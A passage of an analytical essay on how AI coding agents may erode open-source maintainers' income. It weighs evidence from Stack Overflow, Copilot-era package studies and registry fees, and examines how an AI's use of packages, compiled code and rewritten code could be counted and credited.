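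Paid support suits software whose users lose money if it fails for even a few hours. Walling recalled that the email-marketing company Drip relied on Sidekiq, which queues a program's tasks to run in the background. Drip paid $1,000 for each installation, and he would gladly have paid more. Priority support mattered to the company when something went wrong on a Saturday.

A few larger companies can be enough to support a maintainer. To earn the $58,700 from the paper's main example, a maintainer would need about 147 new buyers a year at $400 each, but only six companies with support contracts at $10,000 a year. Walling knows a few companies that sell components to developers at the lower price and also earn a good deal from packages of $5,000 to $10,000 for larger teams. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that large enterprises made up more than 69% of the market for open-source services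 in 2022. A maintainer whose users are mostly hobbyists or small teams has far fewer such customers to sell to.

Large companies may also pay for extra features or different licence terms. For example, the AGPL, an open-source licence, requires anyone who changes a program and offers it as an online service to share the changes with its users. A company that wants to keep its changes private can buy a separate licence without this condition. The seller needs the right to license all the code this way, which is hard to get if hundreds of volunteers wrote it and kept their copyright.

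### Charges on heavy users of registries

The Register argues that companies that download huge amounts from registries should pay for access, even though the code remains free. It cites an analysis by Brian Fox, Sonatype's chief technology officer, who found that fewer than 1% of IP addresses account for 82% of the demand on Maven Central.

Fox has given similar figures elsewhere. In Sonatype's *Maven Central and the Tragedy of the Commons*, he wrote that 1% of addresses used 83% of the bandwidth. On the podcast Open Source Security (2025), he said that less than 1% of addresses drove more than 80% of the traffic. All these numbers come from Sonatype's own data, and they count addresses, not companies. Many customers of one cloud provider can share an address, and about 80% of the traffic comes from the largest cloud providers' infrastructure. Fox wrote that Sonatype usually could not contact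 heavy users because it did not know who they were. Sonatype would therefore need more than these figures to know whom to bill.

So far, Sonatype has limited heavy downloading from Maven Central without charging for it. It blocks the heaviest users briefly at first and can block them for up to 30 days if they repeatedly exceed the limits, according to its *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits*. The limits affect only the top few percent of traffic, but Sonatype will gradually tighten them. It advises companies to keep local copies of packages, and it also sells software for doing so. Bitrise, a service that builds apps automatically, ran into the limits in April and May 2026 and changed its systems in response, as Benei describes in *Open Source Registries Are Changing*.

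A charge for each download would encourage companies to keep local copies of packages. A company that downloads a package 10,000 times a day at a tenth of a cent each would pay $3,650 a year. If it kept a local copy and downloaded the package once a day, it would pay about 37 cents a year. The charge would reduce the registry's costs but be a poor source of income for maintainers.

Sonatype's new fees apply to publishing packages, not downloading them. From 1 October 2026, under Sonatype's *Clarifying Maven Central Publisher Tiers and Commercial Use* (2026), an organization needs a paid subscription if it exceeds the free limits and has no exemption. It also needs one if any of its packages supports a commercial product or service, however little it publishes. Ordinary community projects can still publish for free.

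Sonatype's *Maven Central Publishing Limits* sets the limits at about 1,170 files, 78 megabytes or seven releases a month, which is roughly where the top 10% of publishers begin. In *An Update on Maven Central Publisher Pro* (2026), Sonatype postponed enforcement until October after feedback from publishers and decided not to base prices mainly on these limits, because the number of files is a poor measure of commercial value. Its guidance on the limits gives no prices.

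These fees could take money from open-source businesses, such as companies that sell a service and publish free Java packages to help customers use it. Codename One, whose software helps programmers build mobile apps, reported 19,962 files and 27 releases, against guidelines of 1,000 files and seven releases. It began moving its packages to its own hosting because it did not want to pass the cost on to its users. In an online discussion with Fox, a developer who makes only two releases a year complained that even one full release would exceed the limits.

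Sonatype uses the fees to help pay for Maven Central. It used to cover all the hosting and bandwidth costs itself, according to its *Producer Terms* (2026). Other registries also depend on a few companies or foundations while most large users pay nothing, as the registries' operators complained in the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free*. Seldo wants registries to share such fees with maintainers, but Maven Central's published rules do not provide for paying them.

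### Restricting the code

Some companies protect their sales by limiting what others can see or do with their code. The table compares the main ways they do this.

| Restriction | What it protects | What users lose | Still open source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the source | New code, against copying and inspection | The ability to check, repair or host the full product | No, but earlier open-source releases stay open |
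| Hiding the tests | Checks that would help an AI copy the program | An easy way to test their own changes | Yes, if the code keeps an open-source licence |
| Using the AGPL | Access to changes that rivals make | The right to keep changes private when offering the program online | Yes |
| Banning rival hosting | Sales of the project's own hosted version | A choice of hosting companies | No |
| Delaying open release | Sales based on recent versions | The right to use recent versions in a competing product | Only after the delay |

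Cal.com, an alternative to the appointment-booking service Calendly, closed its source in April 2026. It argued that AI tools can now search public code for security flaws, which makes publishing it "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". Users can still get a smaller version under the MIT licence, but it lacks features for teams, automated workflows and company logins. Businesses are likely to pay for those features, so closing the source also protects Cal.com's revenue.

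The security argument for closing the code is not decisive, because attackers can still probe the service for flaws, while friendly outsiders can no longer read the code and report the flaws they find. Discourse, which makes software for online forums, disagreed with Cal.com within days and kept its code open. Bleasel sides with Discourse because he thinks users' trust comes from the people who read the code.

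In February, the drawing-software company tldraw suggested moving its tests to a private repository. Tests check that a program behaves as intended, so a coding agent can use them to find and correct mistakes in a copy. Steve Ruiz of tldraw later said the suggestion was mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public. A developer who considered the same idea on the blog jmmv.dev thought secret tests would be awkward to manage and go against free-software principles. Secret tests would also make contributing harder, because outsiders could not check their changes before submitting them.

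The same developer had long preferred permissive licences but now wonders whether to use the AGPL, because AI makes it easy to modify someone else's project and release it as a rival. The AGPL would let the original maintainer use the rival's changes. But a rival who obeyed the licence could still use AI to add features faster than the maintainer could review them. The maintainer would then have to do much more work or risk losing users.

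A ban on rival hosting goes further. Elastic, which makes search software, and Redis, which makes a fast data store, introduced such restrictions after cloud providers began selling hosted versions of their products. Both companies later added the AGPL as an option, so their software is open source again. This suggests that an open-source licence had commercial value for them, even though it allows rivals to host the software.

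The Functional Source License, which Sentry introduced in 2023, is a compromise that delays open-source release. It lets people read, change and use the code but not offer it in a competing product, and each version becomes open source after two years. This gives the company a head start, but anyone who insists on open-source terms must use a version that is at least two years old and may lack recent security fixes.

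All these licences restrict the use of existing code, so they offer little protection if an AI can rebuild the program without copying it. They work best for a company that owns its code and sells a complete application. If developers use a package as only one part of their own programs, a stricter licence may lead them to choose another package.

### Packages with little to sell

The maintainer of follow-redirects, a small package that axios depends on, could use few of these routes. Programmers receive it automatically when they install axios, so they are unlikely to see an offer of paid support or a sponsor's name. It runs inside their own programs, so the maintainer can't sell hosting. It does one narrow job, so few companies would pay for extra features. If its licence became stricter, the maintainers of axios could replace it.

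Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats packages as alike except in quality. In practice, infrastructure packages can have many dependents but little visibility. Applications often have few dependents but high visibility, which makes them more vulnerable to a loss of engagement but also gives them more to sell.

An intermediary can sell on behalf of packages that have no customers. Tidelift, for example, sold companies a subscription covering many packages and paid the maintainers to keep their packages to agreed standards. This spared each maintainer the work of finding customers, but companies still had to decide the subscription was worth buying.

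Few maintainers earned much from any source even before coding agents became common. The Register cites a 2024 Tidelift report in which 60% of maintainers were unpaid and only 26% of the others, or about one maintainer in ten overall, earned more than $1,000 a year from their work.

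## The view that open source needs no replacement income

Several programmers responded to "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" by arguing that maintainers have little income to lose to AI if only about one in ten ever earned more than $1,000 a year. Others argue that open source never depended on one business model, or that AI makes projects so much cheaper to run that maintainers can manage with less income.

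### Few projects earned money from engagement

In February 2026, readers of the technology site Slashdot discussed the paper by Koren and colleagues. One, in a highly rated comment, called the business model the paper describes "a minority of open source" and said support contracts and company contributions were more typical. Another had hardly ever seen advertising on a documentation page and could not see how visits brought in money. A third, writing in Firefox on Linux, thought the problem affected virtually none of the software they were using.

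In the model's terms, these readers believe that α, the share of maintainers' income that doesn't depend on usage, is already high. At 70% adoption, if AI-mediated users bring in no income, α must be at least 84% for developers to start as many projects as before, but only about 35% for users to stay as well off. Critics who expect open source to be fine may mean that users will be as well off as before.

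Many projects do not ask visitors for money. Tsakpinis, Raube and Pretschner (2026), in *Why Authors and Maintainers Link (or Don’t Link) Their PyPI Libraries*, note that many Python packages lack links to a donation platform or to their source code. They sent surveys to 50,000 authors and maintainers to find out why, and received more than 1,400 responses. A package without a donation link has few donations to lose when fewer people visit its pages.

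Other Slashdot readers replied that most of the money may go to large projects, while most projects are small. Both sides can be right. Suppose ten large projects each receive $1 million a year from contracts and salaries, and 90 small ones each earn $10,000 from engagement. α is then 92% for the whole group, well above the threshold, but zero for each small project. If 70% of users move to AI, each small project loses $7,000 a year, yet the group's total income falls by less than 6%.

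Whether that loss matters depends on how much the large projects need the small ones. One reader answered the Firefox user with an example from a test version of Debian, another Linux system, where Firefox could not play video on most websites because it could not connect to the FFmpeg libraries. The cause was how Debian had packaged the libraries, not a lack of funding, but the example shows that a well-funded program can stop working because of a component its users never see.

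Koren and colleagues instead answer that their model also counts reputation and job offers as income, so an unpaid volunteer can lose a great deal. Koren asked Learner why a developer who wants to be popular among people should "write something that is only used by machines".

This reply does not cover people who write software for themselves and don't mind if others use it, which is how one Slashdot reader described open source. The economists' model does not include such developers, who would write the program whatever the reward. But they might stop documenting it and fixing faults that affect only other people if nobody noticed that extra work.

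### What is known about α

The evidence on α is thin. Koren and colleagues support their view that it is often well below 84% by citing, in a footnote, their earlier section on the composition of maintainers' income. That section lists the ways maintainers benefit but does not give the share of income from each. Its one relevant figure is large enterprises' 69% share of the market for open-source services, which describes the buyers but not how they found the seller. A company that hired a consultant after reading a package's documentation would be part of the 69%, even though the sale depended on engagement.

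By a rough calculation, α depends heavily on the value of reputation. Organizations contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year, mostly in employees' working time, and little of that depends on visits to documentation. If all of it counts as independent of usage, α reaches the 84% threshold as long as maintainers' total gains from engagement are worth no more than about $1.5 billion a year. Payments through GitHub Sponsors, at about $24 million a year, are far below that limit. But if open-source work raised the pay of 150,000 developers by $10,000 each, that alone would reach it. For the lower threshold of 35%, the limit is about $14 billion a year.

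The doubters could therefore be right about open source as a whole if its effect on careers is small. Koren and colleagues do not estimate that effect.

### Open source as a way of developing software

Whitacre agrees with the economists about Tailwind Labs, and writes that the problem "is real, and affects real people". But he regards open source as a way of developing software, and thinks it can survive the failure of a business built on it.

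Tailwind CSS has outlived its template business, which partly supports him. But Shopify now pays the maintainers, so the project did receive replacement income.

In the economists' example, open source loses 70% of its packages at 70% adoption, not all of them, and it could still be a way of developing software after that loss. Whitacre's argument is a good answer to the paper's title, but it does not address whether the remaining packages would be enough for the people who rely on open source.

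Whitacre concludes that vibe coding makes better funding more urgent. In May 2026, three months after he published the essay, he retired from the technology industry, writing that AI "took the last of the wind out of my Open Source sails". He was discouraged while working as Sentry's head of open source, the kind of paid job that is safe from AI in the model.

### Projects that are cheaper to start and maintain

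Whitacre's main evidence that AI helps open source is OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can run on their own computers. Peter Steinberger built it by vibe coding. In three months it became the 14th most popular project on GitHub, with more stars than the official copy of Linux there. Users organized scores of meetups, and Steinberger planned to hand the project to a foundation instead of selling it. Geerling (2026) reports in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that OpenAI hired Steinberger in February, so a popular project can evidently still lead to a job.

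The Craft suite, a set of twelve open-source programs built with AI and modelled on products such as Adobe Photoshop and Microsoft Word, has also attracted outsiders. Malo and colleagues found that 2,075 outsiders reported issues and 876 offered changes in the suite's first 12 days of public development. However, OpenClaw and the Craft suite are applications that people choose by name, while the economists' argument applies most directly to packages that a coding agent chooses for its user.

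It is too early to tell whether such projects will last. The median program in the Craft suite is 50% ready for real work, according to the suite's own plans. Two engineers who built the core of OpenClaw told The Wall Street Journal that software produced by prompting without careful design and testing will not last (*Vibe-Coded AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding the World With Potentially Dangerous Code*, 2026).

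A better example of upkeep is WP Document Revisions, an add-on for the website software WordPress that Ben Balter started as a student in 2011. It runs on more than 2,000 sites, including the intranet of the UK Ministry of Justice. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) explains that he had almost abandoned the project because he had to spend an evening catching up each time he returned to it. He made seven commits (recorded changes to the code) in 2023 and four in 2024. By 7 November 2026, the project had 756 commits for the year, its highest annual total. AI agents working for Balter, who was still unpaid, made 478 of them, and he read every change.

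In his account, projects die when catching up is harder than ignoring them, and agents make catching up easier. If this is generally true, many volunteers could keep going without new income. In a discussion of the paper by Koren and colleagues on the forum of Plone, an open-source system for managing websites, one participant similarly argued that experienced developers have little time for community projects and that AI can help them contribute more. Another replied that most developers were using it to send in careless work.

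But Balter's plugin also survived because of engagement. In 2017 a user named Neil James reported a fault in it. He became in effect a co-maintainer and has made more than a thousand contributions. From 2019 he did most of the work in nearly every year until the agents arrived. Both releases in 2024 went out on the day a developer at the Ministry of Justice asked for them, and Balter learned from those requests that the ministry used his plugin. If an agent had installed the plugin and worked around its faults, James and the developer might never have contacted him.

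The economists' formulas give a rough estimate of the savings needed. If 70% of users go through AI and bring in nothing, income per user falls by 70%. The number of released packages then stays the same if the cost of releasing and maintaining each one also falls by 70%. For developers to start as many projects as before, the labour cost of building them would have to fall by about 80% as well. Users would then be 49% better off than before AI, even with no replacement income. The paper does not include this case. Balter's experience makes such savings conceivable for some old projects, but he does not report how many hours he used to spend or spends now.

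### Questions on Stack Overflow

The doubters' case would be stronger if people still engaged with projects as much as before. The most widely cited evidence that engagement has fallen comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions.

Koren and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who compared Stack Overflow with similar platforms whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other platforms. The comparison is important because Stack Overflow was already in decline. According to Malo and colleagues, new questions peaked at about 207,000 a month in March 2014 and fell by 36.7% between 2017 and 2022.

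The later fall was much larger, from 112,934 questions a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026, a drop of 99.1%. There is no comparable estimate of how much of this fall AI caused. Slashdot readers also blamed the site's treatment of newcomers and said most common questions already had answers. The decline may also reinforce itself. Learner reports that the response rate has halved from around 80%, which gives people less reason to ask there.

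Programmers have stopped asking one another for help on Stack Overflow, but maintainers have not necessarily lost the same share of their income, because nobody paid them for questions there. An answer on the site could bring a package attention, but it could also save its maintainer from having to help. Traffic to Tailwind's documentation, which did lead to sales, fell by only about 40%, less than the number of questions.

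The 25% estimate also covers a period that ended almost two years before anyone used the term "vibe coding". It measures what happened when people could ask a chatbot their questions. Much of the conversation continues in private. Johannes Wachs, who co-wrote a 2023 paper on Stack Overflow's decline, told Learner that people still produce this kind of data but that it now goes to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Maintainers cannot see those conversations or gain a reputation from them.

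Staltz (2026), in *AI Has Taken Over Open Source*, looked at date pickers, the small calendars on which website visitors select a day. Google searches for "React date picker" have fallen by about 80% since 2024, while downloads of the package react-datepicker have grown faster and faster. The economists would expect this if agents choose packages for their users. But this is only one package, and a person who stops searching for a date picker may never have been likely to pay for one.

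### The experiment with six coding models

Koren's group tested the link between AI recommendations and engagement more directly in the experiment with six coding models that Learner reported. Downloads of the packages that the models often recommended rose without a matching rise in engagement.

Learner gives no figures and does not say how the researchers measured engagement. The experiment may have developed from the test with 100 websites that Koren described in April.

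The result does not show that maintainers are worse off than before. Suppose 1,000 people a month visit a package's website, and AI then brings the package 2,000 users who never visit. Engagement per user falls by two thirds, but the maintainer still has 1,000 visitors. Income falls only if some of the 2,000 would otherwise have come to the website. To find out, the researchers would need to compare the change in visits at the recommended packages with the change at similar packages that the models rarely chose.

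Downloads and human attention can also differ for reasons unrelated to coding agents. *ADK Arena* (2026) compares software kits for building AI agents. Anthropic's kit has 3,300 GitHub stars and 103.8 million downloads a month, while Pydantic AI has 16,700 stars and 23.4 million downloads, or about 22 times as many stars per download. *ADK Arena* attributes the difference to other packages that depend on Anthropic's kit, which cause machines to download it constantly although few people have a reason to star it.

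Stars are a weak measure of what a maintainer gains. In a field experiment, *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), researchers bought stars for randomly selected GitHub projects containing new Python packages and found no discernible effect on downloads, reported issues or offers of code. A star from a real user suggests that someone looked at the project, but a fall in stars does not show that the maintainer has lost customers or job offers.

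### Python and R after GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, an earlier AI tool that suggests code as a programmer types, provides a better comparison. It fully supported Python but not R, a language for statistics. In October 2021 it became available in more code editors, and the number of people with access rose from under 5,000 to about 100,000 in a month. In *Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software*, Batikas (2026) used this difference in support to study 1,351 packages that exist in both languages, over 36 months. He presented the results at the US National Bureau of Economic Research in July.

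Because the same packages appear on both sides of the comparison, changes in any one package's popularity largely cancel out. Batikas estimated the effect of making Copilot available, whether or not a given programmer used it. Some R programmers used Copilot too, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one. As a check, he repeated the analysis as if Copilot had arrived a year earlier and found no effect on market concentration.

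Downloads of the Python versions rose by 10.3% compared with the R versions, and forks (copies of a project's code) rose by 2.6%. Batikas counts forks as engagement, so by his measure engagement grew, which counts against the claim that AI assistance always reduces it. But downloads grew about four times as much as forks, so there were roughly 7% fewer forks per download, a change in the direction the economists predict.

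The gains were also uneven. Batikas divided the packages into quarters by how many other projects depended on them before Copilot. Only the top quarter gained more new dependents, about 0.22 more per package each month. Copilot-type models suggested packages in that quarter 2.33 times as often as others.

To measure the effect on variety, he used entropy, which is higher when projects spread their dependencies more evenly over many packages. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the "effective" number of packages, the number of equally popular packages that would produce the same spread. Entropy fell by 0.030, so the effective number fell by about 3%, or 28 out of 961. A comparison of Rust with Haskell, two other programming languages, gave a similar result, with a fall in entropy of 0.055.

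The most useful finding for the dispute about income is that total engagement can rise even as it becomes harder to get new projects used in other people's software. The study is less informative about agents, because programmers using Copilot's suggestions still decided which packages to install and may well have read the documentation first. Batikas regards his results as a lower bound because an agent adds the dependencies itself. He did not measure documentation visits, sales or donations.

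### More packages, but for how long?

If the loss of engagement were already discouraging developers, one would expect fewer new packages. Their number has grown very quickly in 2026.

| New packages per month | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| npm, all packages | about 40,000 (second half of 2025) | about 100,000 (spring) |
| npm, packages with at least 100 downloads a week | about 3,000 (mid-2025) | more than 10,000 (spring) |
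| PyPI, all packages | about 13,000 (March 2025) | more than 25,000 (March) |

The npm figures come from Staltz, who works for the security company Socket. To estimate how many packages AI had helped to write, he looked for long dashes in their descriptions, because AI models use them unusually often. The share of new packages with one rose from 5% to about 30%. That is an increase of roughly 28,000 packages a month, or nearly half of the total growth. AI probably helped with many packages without one, too.

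The minimum of 100 weekly downloads removes many dead packages, but the threshold is low. Security companies, including Socket, automatically copy every package, and those copies may count as downloads. Staltz adds that some authors may be inflating their download numbers. He also grouped packages by the month they were created and counted those in use now. Packages from 2016 have had ten years to fall out of use, while those from 2026 have had a few months, which makes the recent rise look steeper than it was.

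The PyPI figure is from Gallagher and Dimmendaal's *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026). On 12 March they reported no general rise in new Python packages after ChatGPT and concluded that AI had not made developers as a whole ten times more productive. In April they added a note about the sudden increase in March. Malo and colleagues place the upturn earlier, around February 2025, although the best-fitting date varies by registry.

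Gallagher and Dimmendaal also examined upkeep, which is closer to the question of whether maintainers need an income. They took the 15,000 Python packages with the most downloads in December 2025, grouped them by year of first release and counted how many updates each received as it aged. The typical package first released after ChatGPT had 13 releases in its first year, compared with six for one from 2014, but much of that increase came before AI coding tools. In every group, updates became less frequent with age, as they had before those tools.

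If agents had been reviving neglected projects on a large scale, as they revived Balter's, older packages should have received more updates. Updates to those packages had not increased by January 2026, when the data end. Balter's busiest year came after that, so the same count a year later could give a different result.

Popular packages about AI were the exception. Those created after ChatGPT came out had 21 to 26 releases in their first year, while other popular packages had about ten. Gallagher and Dimmendaal suggest that people who build AI tools may be better at using them, or that investors' money has paid for more work. The second explanation would weaken the doubters' case, because it would mean that the best-maintained new packages are those with plenty of income.

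Newer projects may also have fewer contributors. In a small sample of open-source alternatives to commercial products, Malo and colleagues found a median of four contributors for recent projects and 167 for those from before ChatGPT. The older projects had more time to recruit people, so the gap will probably narrow. But a project with four contributors is at greater risk if one leaves.

### The missing data on incomes

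None of these studies tracks maintainers' earnings. Tailwind Labs disclosed that its revenue fell, but one company cannot represent thousands of projects, and it had other problems besides AI. Learner gives the similar example of Josh Comeau, who sells web development courses. His 2026 course had only a third as many enrolments as earlier ones, and colleagues reported similar declines. As with Tailwind's templates, people may not have found the courses or may have used a chatbot instead.

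The large surveys of open-source funding date from 2024, before coding agents became common. GitHub publishes the total paid through its sponsorship service, but this does not show whether sponsors found a project by reading its documentation or from a list of dependencies. A useful study would survey the same maintainers each year about how much they received from sales, donations, grants and wages, and how their customers and employers had found them. It could compare packages that coding agents often recommend with similar ones they rarely choose.

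It would also have to include maintainers who quit when their income fell and developers who decided not to start a project, because a survey of active maintainers would miss both. The economists' main prediction is that more developers will decide not to start projects, and these developers do not appear in download counts or package registries.

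## Whether an AI's use of a project can be counted and credited

Sharing revenue by usage requires a record of which projects agents use. Koren and colleagues expect this record to be cheap to keep, writing that coding assistants "already identify which packages they import". They are largely right about packages that an agent installs by name. Use is much harder to count for compiled code and for code that an agent writes after learning from a project.

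### The traces of one request

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to add a login page to a Python website. The site must store passwords safely, so the agent chooses bcrypt, a package that scrambles them.

*The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent can import a package such as bcrypt without mentioning it in its reply. The AI company can still find the installation command in the agent's log. But counting these commands misses packages that were already installed and includes packages that the agent tried and removed. The count also depends on how the agent works, because an agent that sets up a fresh copy of the user's project for each of 200 tasks installs bcrypt 200 times, while one that keeps the same copy installs it once.

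The agent then adds bcrypt to the manifest, a file that lists the program's direct dependencies. Software can easily check this step. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that looks up each package an agent declares and blocks outdated versions. In tests with two agents, 96 runs would have used an outdated version, and the tool moved 91 of them to the latest release. Such a tool could also count each declaration. The manifest leaves out indirect dependencies, but many installers also write a "lockfile" that lists every package they installed.

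The registry records a download when it sends bcrypt to the agent. It records nothing if the computer already has a saved copy. If the website's owner has set up automatic tests that reinstall everything after each change, one website can produce thousands of downloads.

The running website would provide the best evidence of use, because it calls bcrypt whenever someone logs in. But it runs on the owner's servers, so the AI company cannot see those calls unless the program reports them. Few businesses would accept such reporting, which would be far more intrusive than the data collection Koren and colleagues have in mind.

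The most practical method is probably to read the lockfile when the agent finishes and count each package once per project per month. This takes little work, but it gives a package that the whole program relies on the same credit as one it hardly needs. Maintainers would also be paid when an agent used their package without needing it. Lulla and Zhang cite a study in which eight language models used popular packages such as NumPy, a Python package for calculations, unnecessarily in roughly 45% of cases.

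### Dividing credit among dependencies

Even a perfect list of packages does not determine how much each maintainer should get. Suppose an agent installs package A, which needs B and C, and C needs D. The project generates $1 for maintainers. The table shows four ways of dividing the $1. For the last one, A has 1,000 lines of code, B has 7,000, C has 1,500 and D has 500.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
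|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay direct dependencies only | $1.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay every package equally | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Each package passes half to its own dependencies | 50¢ | 25¢ | 12.5¢ | 12.5¢ |
| Pay by lines of code | 10¢ | 70¢ | 15¢ | 5¢ |

The maintainer of D gets between nothing and 25 cents for the same work, and B's gets between nothing and 70 cents.

Maintainers could also change their packages to earn more. If A's maintainer moves two parts of it into new packages, equal division gives that person three of six shares, or 50 cents instead of 25. When each package passes on half, the maintainer's total rises from 50 cents to 75. If the scheme pays by lines of code, maintainers gain nothing by splitting a package, but they can earn more by padding it, and an agent can write the extra lines for almost nothing. The scheme could treat all packages by one maintainer as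 a single package, but someone would have to check whether the maintainer had registered packages under different names.

Paying only direct dependencies removes the reward for splitting, but it leaves nothing for packages such as follow-redirects.

Two projects that install the same package can also have different indirect dependencies. Anugerah and Martin-Jones found that the latest version of webpack, a popular npm tool, has millions of possible sets of dependencies, depending on the circumstances of the installation. A company therefore has to read each project's lockfile, because it can't work out the indirect dependencies once and reuse the result.

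### Compiled code that appears in no list

A lockfile lists only the software that an installer handles as packages. NumPy owes much of its speed to OpenBLAS, a library for matrix calculations. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *the c shaped hole in package management* that NumPy's download contains a compiled copy of OpenBLAS but does not list it as a dependency. The OpenBLAS maintainers would therefore earn nothing when NumPy is used, even under a rule that pays indirect dependencies.

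Compiled code is one reason Vlad Miricioiu's scans for the Open Source Pledge had "so many holes", as he told RedMonk. He estimates that about 20% of Python packages depend on compiled code, according to the summary of his talk in EuroPython's *Binary Dependencies* (2026). Ecosyste.ms, an index Nesbitt created, contains 24.6 billion dependency relationships but lacks those that nobody has recorded.

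cURL is an extreme case. Its creator puts the number of installations at some thirty billion in *Dependency tracking is hard* (2026). GitHub, which hosts hundreds of millions of projects, lists one that depends on it, and that project seems to have named cURL by mistake. cURL is written in C, a language that never developed a standard registry, and it often arrives with the operating system.

Nesbitt and Miricioiu are working on a way to find these libraries. A compiled program contains the names of outside functions it calls. If a program calls SSL_connect, for example, it probably uses the encryption library OpenSSL. The two want to collect such names from many packages and match them to the libraries that provide the functions. Miricioiu's project *bindep* is developing tools for this. A proposed Python standard would let authors declare compiled dependencies themselves, but it has been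 a draft since 2023.

The claim that the infrastructure for revenue sharing already exists is wrong for these libraries. An AI company could start paying for declared packages while the research continues, but the first payments would leave out some of the most widely used software.

### Code that an agent writes instead of importing

In February 2026, Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, used AI to rebuild most of Next.js in under a week. Cloudflare now recommends the replacement, vinext, to its customers. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes spending a couple of hours planning with Claude and then giving it one task at a time. Claude wrote the code and tests for each task. If a test failed, Claude received the error message and tried again. After more than 800 sessions and about $1,100 in usage costs, vinext covered 94% of the functions that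 Next.js offers to programmers.

Faulkner credits much of this to the Next.js team. Claude's training data included Next.js's documentation and years of public discussion, so the model already had information about how the framework should behave. Claude could also check the copy using Next.js's thousands of tests, some of which Faulkner's team took directly.

A count of imports would miss all of this. vinext is built on another open-source tool, Vite, so a website that uses vinext could earn money for Cloudflare and for Vite's maintainers, but nothing for the makers of Next.js. vinext also continues to draw on Next.js, since Cloudflare's agents, according to Bleasel, follow its development version every day to keep vinext up to date.

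An AI company could detect part of this use from its agent's log, which would record the files the agent read. Faulkner, for example, saw the model open the internal code of Next.js to track down a bug. A scheme could count reading a project's code as use, but agents read many files that turn out to be irrelevant, and it is unclear how much credit a project should get for being read compared with being imported.

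Knowledge from training leaves no such record. When an agent writes a small cache (a temporary store that saves a program from repeating work), the log shows the finished code but not which projects in the training data the model learned it from. Researchers are looking for ways to trace a model's output back to its training data. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that people specify what attribution they need in each case, so that researchers can build methods to provide it. According to the paper, the negotiation over laws and norms is only beginning.

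Better tracing methods might not help maintainers much when many projects contain the same knowledge. If 5,000 projects contain similar caches and the agent's version earns $1, an equal split gives each project a fiftieth of a cent. Tracing would be more useful for a distinctive project such as Next.js, where most of the relevant knowledge comes from one source.

### Whether payment would encourage rewriting

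Agents are already writing more code themselves, even though AI companies pay nothing when agents import a package. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* compares how five Claude models responded to the same prompts, such as "add caching", which didn't name a tool. It covers 810 responses from each model. The share in which the model wrote its own code rose from 11% with Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% with Fable 5. For caching, it rose from zero to 57%. Amplifying sells this kind of test to software vendors. Many of the alternatives were commercial services, so the figures don't measure how often agents replaced open-source packages. In Amplifying's comparison of Claude with OpenAI's Codex, Claude wrote its own system for switching features on and off in 41% of cases, and Codex did so in 40%.

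Security is another reason to avoid packages. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can use the package to get into programs that depend on it. After such an attack on the Python package litellm, Karpathy said he preferred to have a model reproduce simple functions, according to *PyPI supply chain attack via litellm and the dependency risk problem*. Cloudflare's Dane Knecht told LeadDev that it often makes sense to cut dependencies "unless they're truly needed".

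A fee for each import would add a financial reason for agents to write their own code instead. If an agent can write a cache for 3 cents' worth of computing, importing one would be cheaper at a fee of 1 cent but not at 5 cents. An AI company could also rebuild a large package once and use its own version everywhere. At 1 cent per import, a $1,100 replacement would pay for itself after 110,000 imports if it needed no upkeep, but upkeep could cost far more than the first version. In vinext's first week, Vercel reported seven security flaws and the security firm Hacktron found 24, according to Bleasel.

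If the AI company shares a fixed percentage of its revenue instead, it saves nothing when its agents rewrite a package's code rather than import it, but maintainers can still lose money. Suppose the company divides $1,000 equally among 1,000 imports, and 100 of them are of a caching package, which earns $100. If agents write their own caches in 57 of those 100 cases, the package's share falls to about $46, and the other $54 goes to packages that agents still import. Maintainers lose money when agents have learned to replace their work, perhaps by training on it.

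A small change to an agent's instructions might also shift payments. Lulla and Zhang have published a plan to test this, but no results. They plan to run Claude Code and Codex on five programming projects, each in Python and JavaScript, telling the agent in some runs to prefer existing libraries and in others to prefer custom code. If one sentence makes a large difference, an AI company that paid per import could reduce its bill by adding a sentence favoring custom code to its agent's default instructions. Auditors would need to see those instructions as well as the usage data.

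### Noisy counts

Downloads are the easiest usage data to get, because registries publish them, but they can change enormously for reasons unrelated to the number of users. For example, programmers can install OpenAI's agent, Codex, as an npm package. From 30 April to 6 May 2026, its daily downloads jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then returned to normal. Amplifying's *npm downloads* attributes this 30- to 50-fold jump to automated traffic around a new release. The busiest week had 130.5 million downloads, compared with about 6 million in an ordinary week. If npm packages were paid by download, OpenAI would have earned about 22 times as much that week as in an ordinary one.

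Downloads can also fall while use grows. In late April, Anthropic began recommending that people install Claude Code without npm. Claude Code's weekly npm downloads dropped from about 13 million to 8 million, although Amplifying sees no sign that fewer people were using the tool.

A scheme can smooth out a brief jump in the count by averaging over several months or ignoring extreme weeks. Neither method corrects for a lasting change in how people install a package, or for someone who inflates the count slowly.

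### What the experiments with fake popularity show

*Social Proof is in the Pudding* reports two experiments from 2023 that show how easily people can inflate these counts. The first involved GitHub stars for 622 new Python packages. Shen and Sood chose 100 of the packages at random, asked people they knew to star them, and bought 50 stars each for 25 of them. Compared with packages left alone, the typical package gained 19 stars if none were bought for it and 69 if they were.

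In the second experiment, the researchers used a script to download 4,814 packages 100 times each over six days and compared them with 19,102 others. The script avoided saved copies, so every download reached PyPI's official statistics, where it counted as a human download. Like the extra stars, the fake downloads had no detectable effect on real downloads or on activity on GitHub.

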